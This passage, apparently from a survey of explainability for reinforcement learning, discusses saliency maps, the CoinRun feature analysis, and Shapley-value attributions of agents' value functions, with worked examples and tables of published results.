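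Greydanus and colleagues could compare actor and critic directly because their A3C agents had both outputs in one network. The two maps generally highlighted very different regions. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien before the critic's map did, and they took this as a sign that the critic was anticipating the reward for hitting it. In Breakout, the critic's map was almost blank until shortly before the agent began to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Within 20 frames it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70. They concluded that the agent had learned the value of tunnelling, which lets the ball bounce above the wall and hit many bricks.

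Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to copy an expert player, adding pixels to the top of each frame that revealed the expert's next action. Control networks saw random pixels there. The two kinds of network played similarly, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. This is good evidence that the method can find a cue that drives a policy. However, the test did not cover the critic's maps, and the hints revealed an action, not a reward. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map.

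A map can also help a researcher learn about the rewards indirectly. The agents in Greydanus and colleagues' study played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the actor's maps did not highlight the ghosts. This prompted the researchers to check the reward function, and they found that it did not penalize the agent for being caught by a ghost.

### Testing the explanations

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with a further experiment. None of those three was by Wang, Zahavy or Greydanus and their colleagues.

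Atrey and colleagues argued that a claim of this kind should predict what happens when the game changes. They rewrote each explanation in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then changed the objects in ToyBox, a set of Atari games rebuilt so that experimenters can set their internal state. The game drew the new frame, so it was an ordinary picture instead of a partly blurred one. They tested three hypotheses on agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, using gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

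The first hypothesis was that a Breakout agent had learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them. If so, a tunnel should stay about equally salient when the whole wall of bricks moves sideways. Instead, its saliency fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together also changed the saliency pattern.

The second case concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, so the score did affect play, consistent with the maps. However, the score's saliency hardly changed. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between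 the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies.

None of the three hypotheses held. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the field's use of saliency maps as mainly exploratory.

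The results are stronger evidence against the explanations than against the maps. An agent that has only dug tunnels in one place may have learned nothing about tunnels elsewhere, and a faithful map would then change when the tunnel moves. The tests covered only two games and mostly concerned behaviour rather than the critic's estimates.

### Refinements that explain actions instead of values

Several researchers have tried to make the maps more selective. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) describe a chess position where the best move traps two pieces with a bishop. The white queen plays no part in that move, but removing the queen makes every move much worse, so a map based on V or Q highlights it. Their method, SARFA, is meant to leave the queen out.

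SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax formula:

P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), summed over all actions b

It then calculates Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share when a feature is removed. It also calculates K, which is 1 if the relative values of the other actions stay the same and approaches 0 as they change more. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

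Suppose two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4, and removing an object lowers them to 3 and 2. The highest Q-value falls by 2, so the value saliency is ½ × 2² = 2. But the best action's softmax share is 0.73 both before and after, so Δp is 0, which makes the SARFA saliency 0 too.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who solved puzzles with or without them:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved |
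|---|---|
| None | 56.67% |
| SARFA | 72.41% |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.60% |

SARFA is clearly better for explaining a move, but it is the wrong tool for explaining a value. It is designed to discard any change that shifts all the Q-values equally, and such a change shifts V by the same amount. Saulières reports that Yan and co-authors (2023) measure perturbations through the advantage function, which has the same drawback because the advantage is Q minus V.

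*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency during training and scores maps by how well they match the task-relevant pixels. In five control tasks with altered images, its method had an F1 score of 0.566, where 1 is a perfect match. A high score shows that a map covers the right objects, but not which of them bring reward.

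### Cues and reward sources

A cue is anything in the input that changes the critic's output, while a reward source is an event that pays the agent. The state S from the earlier example has a value of 5.22, of which 2.52 comes from the apple and 2.70 from the gem. Suppose the frame at S shows the gem in the distance, a signpost that points towards it and a rockfall that often blocks the way. The apple is off screen. With hypothetical but plausible outputs, a perturbation map might be based on these figures:

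| Object hidden | Critic's output | Change | Saliency | Reward from the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 2.52 | −2.70 | 3.65 | 10 |
| Signpost | 2.52 | −2.70 | 3.65 | 0 |
| Rockfall | 7.92 | +2.70 | 3.65 | 0 |

The gem, the signpost and the rockfall are equally bright on the map, but only the gem gives a reward. Keeping the sign would distinguish the rockfall from the other two, but not the gem from the signpost. The apple accounts for nearly half the value but doesn't appear on the map, because it isn't visible in the frame.

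The successor representation also measures a sensitivity, but it measures how much a state's value changes with the size of a reward rather than with the image. An analyst can't find this by altering the critic's input, because a trained critic takes an image and has no input for reward size.

Successor features offer a partial link between the two. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the gradient of a value that is a weighted sum of successor features and uses the most salient pixels to guide training. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one could also draw a separate map for each feature. In the example, one map would show which pixels affect the expected apple reward, and another would show which affect the expected gem reward. But the apple and gem labels would come from the successor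 features, which an ordinary critic doesn't have.

### Images outside the critic's training

The table assumes that hiding an object makes the critic respond as if the object were absent. But if the critic never saw anything like the blurred patch in training, its output could be almost anything, and part of the measured change would come from the strangeness of the image. Greydanus and colleagues raise a similar objection to gradient maps, because following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. Atrey and colleagues extend the objection to perturbations in general, including blurs. Outside games, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort tests of saliency maps, which has led researchers to look for more realistic replacements.

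Editing the game state avoids unnatural pixels. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with a critic trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. The agent's input is a list of symbols instead of an image, so the researchers could add or remove a single object exactly.

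Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each test state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe, and left out states in which the agent could have made the pickaxe. The critic assigned the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for random ranking. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. The critic's output therefore depends on the combination, not just on whether a diamond is in view.

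Tools and materials in the agent's inventory, on their own, had the opposite effect. Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late stages of the game, and the late-game inventory lowered the value in both settings for 89.1% of episode pairs. They explain this by noting that each achievement is rewarded only once, so a full inventory indicates that little reward is left. For example, the agent earned a reward during training for making a stone pickaxe, but already having one is a cue for less reward to come.

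These tests keep the sign of the change, which the squared maps lose. But they compare only the order of the values, not whether the differences match the discounted rewards. The size of each change also wouldn't directly give a reward's share. If a diamond adds 1 to the value only when the agent has the pickaxe, removing either object lowers the value by 1, so the two changes add up to 2 even though the reward is 1.

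## What did dissecting the CoinRun value network reveal?

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues attributed a critic's output to one of its hidden layers rather than to pixels. With a pixel map, the viewer has to decide which object a bright patch belongs to, but in the hidden layer they found channels that respond to coins, enemies and other objects. They then tested two of these findings by editing the network's weights.

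### One game, one reward

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The agent has to dodge enemies, stationary buzzsaws and pits of lava to reach the coin at the end of each level, and collecting the coin completes the level. The game generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, and there are no penalties. If the bonus counts as 1, V(s) is the probability that the agent will complete the level, discounted for the time it takes. The discount factor is 0.999, so a delay of 100 steps reduces the coin's discounted value by about 10%.

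Hilton and colleagues trained their agent for about 2 billion steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. The network has no memory and receives one 64 × 64 colour image at a time. A single frame doesn't show motion, so the game draws two squares in the top left corner whose shades encode the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

The image passes through five convolutional layers, which apply small filters at every position. A channel is the output of one filter across all positions. Three dense layers follow. The last has one unit for the value and nine for the actions, so the actor and critic share every layer except that one.

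The researchers had simplified a standard network to make it easier to interpret. They believe the most important change was using fewer convolutional layers, which concentrated the object-detecting channels in the third of the five. They found the other layers much harder to interpret.

### Attribution to a hidden layer

The analysis used integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output among the inputs or activations that produced it. Let A(x) be the activations in the third convolutional layer for image x, and let F be the part of the network from that layer to the value output. The value of x is then V(x) = F(A(x)).

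A simple attribution would multiply each activation by the derivative of F with respect to it. This has the same weakness as a gradient map, which misses a feature once the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients starts with every activation at zero, raises them all in proportion until they reach A(x), and averages the derivative along the way. With a = A(x), the attribution to activation i is

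Bᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from zero to a. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the derivative at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

By the chain rule, F(αa) changes with α at a rate equal to the sum over i of aᵢ times ∂F/∂aᵢ. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in F, so the attributions satisfy

Σᵢ Bᵢ = F(a) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0)

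The brightness of the signpost that a gradient map missed can serve as the activation. As brightness increases from 0 to 1, the output rises to 5.22 over the first half of the path and stays there, so the derivative is 10.44 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average derivative is 5.22, which equals the full change in the output.

The method also avoids counting a joint effect twice, as happens when an analyst removes the diamond and the pickaxe one at a time. If F = a₁a₂ and both activations equal 1, integrated gradients gives each activation 0.5.

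The attributions sum to V(x) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues chose zero as the starting point partly because F(0) was of the same order as the average value. If F(0) were 0.90 and V(x) were 0.95, the attributions would divide only the difference of 0.05 and leave the other 0.90 unattributed. A positive attribution, which the researchers call "good news", therefore raises the prediction above the baseline, and a negative one, "bad news", lowers it.

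### From channels to objects

The third layer has 32 channels, each with activations at many positions, so a single frame produces thousands of attributions. Hilton and colleagues reduced them to a few features with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF).

The researchers calculated attributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a table Z, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. NMF approximates Z as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers, Z ≈ WH. Each row of H defines a feature as a fixed mixture of channels, and each row of W gives the strength of every feature at one position. Since attributions can be negative, the researchers first split each row of Z into its positive and negative parts. For example, a row (0.3, −0.1) becomes (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1).

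NMF also works on activations, but it may then pick out channels that respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the critic's value estimate. NMF on attributions favours channels that affect the estimate. Most of the resulting features consisted almost entirely of one channel.

To find out what a feature detects, the researchers collected the image patches that activated it most strongly and labelled them by hand. Some labels were simple, such as "coin", but others were mixed, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". A feature could also detect unrelated things in different parts of the screen. The coin feature responded to coins on the right and to the speed square in the top left when the agent was moving right at full speed. Looking only at the strongest examples can therefore miss some of what a feature detects.

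A more common technique, gradient-based feature visualization, failed. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. With image classifiers this often produces recognizable patterns, but with the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. Hilton and colleagues tried shifting the image between steps, penalizing extreme colours and changing the objective. They also retrained the agent on more varied graphics and on noisy images. None of this noticeably improved the pictures. They attribute the failure to CoinRun requiring little visual ability, which lets the network rely on small configurations of pixels that work in the game but have unpredictable effects in other images.

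### Values based on misread objects

Hilton and colleagues also used the features to investigate errors in the value estimates. They searched for steps with an unusually high or low generalized advantage estimate, a weighted sum of the TD errors from that step onwards. Such an estimate means things turned out much better or worse than the critic predicted, either by chance or because the prediction was wrong.

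In one case, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step. The attributions showed that a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. In another, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step when the grey-blue agent crouched against a mottled background and activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but the attribution to the agent was larger. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

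An analyst who looked only for real rewards and dangers could not have explained either change. The first diagnosis is plausible because the shape resembled a coin and stood next to a wall, where coins usually are. The second is less certain. Hilton and colleagues report that most features in the buzzsaw frame had both large positive and large negative attributions, and that in such unusual frames a substantial part of the attribution often lies outside the NMF features. They have no good explanation for this. Redrawing each frame without the misleading shape would test the diagnoses more directly, because the value should return to its previous level if they are right.

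### Blinding the agent to an object

The strongest evidence that the network uses these features comes from editing it. Let v be the direction of a feature, written as a list of 32 channel weights. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Hilton and colleagues built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. Because each feature was almost a single channel, this was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

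They made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, then tested each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by the object it hit:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
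| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased the intended kind of failure, except that collisions with right-moving enemies rose from 0.12% to 0.97%. This may be because enemies can change direction.

The last row shows that the blindness was only partial. Making buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by 12.39, or about 39% as much. Repeating the procedure raised that share to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A list of its main features therefore leaves out some of what the value depends on.

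The failure rates also measure the actor's behaviour more directly than they measure the critic's estimates. PPO uses the value to guide training, but a trained agent picks its actions from the policy output. The edit changes a layer that feeds both outputs, so if the edited agent runs into buzzsaws, this shows that the actor relied on the feature. The critic's weights for the same information could be large, small or zero.

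One could test the critic by comparing its output on the same frames before and after the edit. If the buzzsaw feature lowers the value estimate, removing it should raise the estimate when a buzzsaw is near. The edited agent would also be more likely to die near buzzsaws, so its critic would overestimate the value of those states.

### Correlated features and unexpected signs

Most attributions had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but some did not. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it.

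Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens because some features nearly always occur together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also ignore the coin and add 2 for the wall:

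| Weights | Coin and wall in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin +1, wall +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Coin +3, wall −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Coin 0, wall +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three critics make the same predictions during training, so the rewards don't favor any of them. Integrated gradients could recover each critic's weights correctly, but a negative attribution to the wall would not mean that walls are bad for the agent. Similarly, a critic that gives no weight to the coin can predict the coin reward perfectly if every coin is next to a wall.

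Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran into the same difficulty in later work on CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their gradient maps of a critic's value, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it, so they used only the size of each attribution, not its sign. The end wall had a large attribution, while the coin had one only occasionally. They concluded that the wall probably mattered more, but that they could not rule out some role for the coin from the maps alone. They then tested agents with the coin in other places.

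### What the features explain when there is only one reward

The coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, so in every state all of V(s) is expected reward from the coin. The features that Hilton and colleagues found are cues the network uses to predict that reward, not separate sources of value. A buzzsaw carries no penalty, so its negative attribution reflects a lower chance of reaching the coin.

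The features can still help explain why a value is high or low. A value of 0.90 could mean that the agent is certain to reach the coin but is about 100 steps away, or that it is very close but has a 10% chance of dying first. A large negative attribution to a buzzsaw would suggest the second explanation, provided the feature labels and attribution signs are right.

Integrated gradients would not be enough to trace values back to rewards in a game with several rewards. If a platform led to both a coin and a gem, the method would give the platform a single attribution, without showing how much of it came from each. It also would not identify which coins or gems in the training episodes had produced the critic's weights.

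### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues could find interpretable features only when they had trained the agent on many different game levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features at one level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varies, and the third layer detects objects. The game's basic visual patterns and rules hardly vary, and the earlier and later layers were hard to interpret.

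The straightforward explanation for the "only if" half is that a network trained on only a few levels can memorize them, so it doesn't need features that work elsewhere. Hilton and colleagues don't expect the "if" half to hold strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features per agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They looked at whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for the last column, over both researchers as well:

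| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The overall trend is clear, but individual scores varied widely. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, the two researchers' scores were 52.5% and 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues describe the scoring as subjective and noisy. They also say that the researchers could partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value rose, and that they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

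The scoring is also of limited use for tracing a value to its sources, because it measures how much sense the features make to a person rather than how accurately they describe the critic. A feature scored lower if it responded to background objects, since these should not affect the agent's chances. But an agent that has memorized 100 levels may well use the background to recognize where it is. In one such agent, the value rose so smoothly that the researchers suspected it was based on the number of steps left in the level. An attribution to the background could then be correct even though it looks wrong.

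### Later work on related agents

Researchers have since studied other agents trained on Procgen, a collection of 16 randomly generated games that includes a slightly different version of CoinRun. Their results are relevant to parts of Hilton and colleagues' work, but the studies are not close replications of it.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents using two other attribution methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Grad-CAM uses gradients to highlight regions in a convolutional layer, while layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Each agent saw only ten levels, a tenth of the smallest number Hilton and colleagues used. By their hypothesis, agents trained on so few levels should have few interpretable features, so the study can't show whether their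 findings hold for agents trained on many levels.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a similar place. In the first layer, they found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners. Some channels in a slightly deeper layer responded to the mouse that represents the agent, but none responded only to the cheese. They suggest that the network did not need to detect the cheese because its position was predictable, though they also consider that the layer's resolution may have been too low. The first explanation would make this the same problem of correlated features as with the coin and the wall. However, they judged the channels by eye and studied the agent's action probabilities instead of its value estimates.

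*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, presents the clearest challenge to the idea of one channel per object. It describes a network with five convolutional layers, modelled on Hilton and colleagues' and trained on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order to reach a gem. In one experiment, the agent followed the same path several times with a different key, or the gem, at the end. The same channels were active each time, but at different strengths. In the last two convolutional layers, the average activations for different objects were highly correlated, at 0.956 and 0.931.

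The thesis also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. These did not separate the objects either, which suggests that the sharing was not just due to having too few channels. The first layer, however, contained channels specialized for individual objects.

In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go to the green key first in 94%. So activation strength can affect which target the agent chooses, although, according to the summary, such a shift may not work in the same way as the network's normal processing. Most of the results come from one stage in the training of a single agent, and they concern its movements rather than its values. But if a critic used activation strength to represent several rewards,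 NMF might combine them into one feature, and an analyst would have to tell the rewards apart by that feature's strength.

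## What do Shapley values of a value function explain?

Hilton and colleagues had to label hidden channels by hand before they could say which objects raised or lowered a value. If a critic's inputs are already named quantities, such as a car's distance from its destination, an analyst can divide the value among them directly. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort, are a popular way to do this. Several research groups had already applied the rule to trained agents when Beechey, Smith and Şimşek asked what the resulting scores mean in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023).

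### Sharing a result among players

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number v(C) for every coalition C, which is the result those players achieve together. Imagine that the players join one at a time in a random order. A player's marginal contribution is the change in v when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

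φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions C that don't include i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of C join before i.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A coalition scores 1 if it has a majority and 0 if not. Whichever party joins second creates the majority, so each party has a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

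Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the result with all players minus the result with none.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Nullity: a player who never changes the result gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in those two games.

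### Features as players

To explain a critic, the analyst treats the features of a state as the players and the critic's output as the result. But a critic needs a complete state as input, so the analyst has to decide what "the value with only these features known" means. Beechey and colleagues use the average output over all the states that match s on the known features:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) V(s′)

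Here s_C stands for the known features of s, and p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that an agent following its policy is in state s′, given that it observes those features. When no features are known, v is the baseline, the critic's average output over all the states the agent visits.

Take a simplified version of the Crafter test, with a critic that outputs 1 if a diamond is in view and the agent has an iron pickaxe, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. For a state with both objects, the four coalitions have these values:

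| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 |
| Diamond | 0.50 |
| Pickaxe | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The diamond adds 0.25 if it joins first and 0.50 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.375. By symmetry, the pickaxe has the same Shapley value. Together they add up to 0.75, which is the output (1) minus the baseline (0.25). They therefore don't count the joint effect twice, as removing the objects one at a time would.

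### A predictor, not a performance

Beechey and colleagues argue that the Shapley values of a value function explain the critic's predictions but have no meaningful relation to how well the agent performs. Their main example is a small grid in which the best action in every state is to go north. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +10. The agent's position has two coordinates, x and y. States 3 and 4 have a value of 9, and states 1 and 2, which are one row further from the goal, have a value of 8.

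The agent is equally likely to be in any of the four states, so the baseline is 8.5. In state 1, learning y lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, whether or not x is already known. The Shapley value of y is therefore −0.5, and that of x is 0. But knowing y doesn't reduce the agent's return. The agent goes north whatever it knows, so it always collects 8 from state 1.

Features that determine the agent's best move can have Shapley values of 0. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its critic outputs 0 for every position. All nine squares then have a Shapley value of 0, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent will lose unless it blocks.

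In both examples, the critic's estimates assume that the agent continues to see every feature. If it stopped seeing one, its policy and rewards might change, but averaging the critic's outputs doesn't account for that. This is a good reason not to read the scores as measures of performance. It matters less to an analyst who only wants to know how the critic arrives at its estimate, because the critic is a predictor.

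### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The 2025 framework defines a separate game for each of three targets. The behaviour game divides the probability of an action among the features. The outcome game divides the reward the agent actually goes on to collect if it sees only some features in the state being explained and acts normally in every other state. The prediction game is the one described above.

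Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that reads road signs showing a direction and a distance. Its route has two junctions. At the first, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but a left turn would lead to the goal by an equally long route. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn ends the episode. The rewards are the same as in the grid, so the values of the junctions are 8 and 9. Either feature is enough to tell the junctions apart, so direction and distance always get equal scores:

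| Game | Score of each feature at the first junction | Score of each feature at the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (reward collected) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (critic's estimate) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn the right way half the time and collect 4 on average instead of 9. The features share the difference of 5. The prediction scores are much smaller because the critic's estimates differ by only 1 between the two junctions.

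The two scores can also have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess gives a reward of −1. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue has a large positive outcome score because it narrows the possible codes to two. Its prediction score is strongly negative because a clue of 0 would have left only one possible code. An analyst who used the prediction score to measure usefulness would therefore conclude that the clue had hurt the agent.

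Prediction scores are also a poor measure of a feature's general importance. The scores at the two junctions are −0.25 and 0.25, which average to 0. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's prediction score averages to 0 over the states the agent visits, because the baseline is the average over those states.

### The cost of calculating the scores

An exact calculation needs v(C) for every subset C of the features. Eight features have 256 subsets, while 36 have about 69 billion, and each v(C) is an average over the state space. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) avoids this by training two neural networks. The first receives states with some features masked and learns to predict the full output. Because it doesn't receive the masked features, its best prediction is the average, which is v(C). The second learns a score for each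 feature so that the scores in any subset add up to roughly v(C) minus the baseline. A final correction spreads any shortfall equally among the features.

They measured the accuracy in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation. For outcome scores, the mean squared error of each network fell below 0.01, a typical error of less than 0.1. In versions with 24 to 36 features and up to hundreds of billions of states, the networks for behaviour scores settled after about 0.7 to 1.3 million updates each, a manageable amount of training that hardly grew with the size of the game. But nobody can calculate the exact scores for games of that size, and a low training error in the second network means only that it closely matches the first.

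Beechey and Şimşek also tried removing the first network. For each update, they drew one random state that matched the known features and used the output for that state in place of v(C). In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v(C). They also trained the networks for prediction scores alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two network updates per agent update, the error rose sharply as the policy improved, but with ten or more it stayed fairly low.

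### Comparing two actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary Shapley values don't show why an agent prefers one action to another. Their counterfactual Shapley values divide the difference in value between the best action and an alternative, measured using either the two Q-values or the values of the states the actions lead to.

In one of their grids, the best move from the corner is to the right, into a cell worth 11. Of this, 3.2 goes to the first coordinate and 7.8 to the second. Moving up leaves the agent in the corner, which is worth 9, with shares of 3.2 and 5.8. The counterfactual scores are the differences, 0 and 2, so the second coordinate gets all the credit for the better move. That makes sense, because moving right changes only the second coordinate.

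However, the method has the same drawback as SARFA for tracing a value, because it discards whatever the two actions have in common. Shi and colleagues also define the value of a feature subset by training a new policy that sees only those features, so their scores describe these newly trained agents as well as the original critic.

### The choice of background

Shapley values depend on which states the analyst averages over. In the diamond example, suppose the agent has a pickaxe in 90% of states and, independently, sees a diamond in 10%. For the same critic and the same state, the diamond's score rises from 0.375 to 0.855, while the pickaxe's falls to 0.055. The diamond gets most of the credit because most of the states in the baseline already include a pickaxe, while few include a diamond.

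When features are correlated, the analyst also has to choose how to fill in the unknown ones. The conditional method, described above, averages over states that match the known features. The marginal method draws the unknown features from all states, ignoring the known ones. SHAP, a widely used software package, uses the marginal method, according to Beechey and colleagues.

The three hypothetical CoinRun critics from earlier show how much this matters. They use different weights for the coin and the end wall but make the same predictions, because the two objects always appear together. If they appear in half of all frames, the scores in a frame that shows both are:

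| Critic's weights | Conditional scores (coin, wall) | Marginal scores (coin, wall) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin +1, wall +1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Coin +3, wall −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Coin 0, wall +2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |

The conditional scores reflect what each object reveals about the value, so they are the same for all three critics. The marginal scores reflect the weights, but calculating them requires running the critic on frames with a coin and no wall. Such frames never occur in the game, which is why Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method. Neither method shows that the reward comes from the coin and not the wall.

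A feature can get credit even when it has no statistical association with the reward. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that Shapley values give such credit to suppressor variables, with either kind of background. Suppose one sensor measures a gem's brightness plus glare, and another measures only glare. A critic can estimate the gem's worth better by subtracting the second reading from the first. The glare sensor then gets credit for its part in the calculation, although glare alone doesn't predict reward.

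### What a score implies about changes

A positive score does not reliably indicate that more of the feature would raise the value. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such inferences can be no better than random guessing. The result holds for every attribution method that is complete and linear, when the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline. It is linear, roughly, if it scores each term on its own when a model adds up separate terms for separate features. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

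A case with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature has five equally common levels, and two critics respond to it as follows:

| Level of the feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of critic A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Output of critic B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Both critics average 4 and output 5 at level 2, so any complete method must give the feature a score of +1 at that level for both. But raising the feature to level 3 would increase A's output to 6 and reduce B's to 2. Similarly, a score of 0 doesn't mean that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged, because a critic can output its average at level 2 and something very different at levels 1 and 3.

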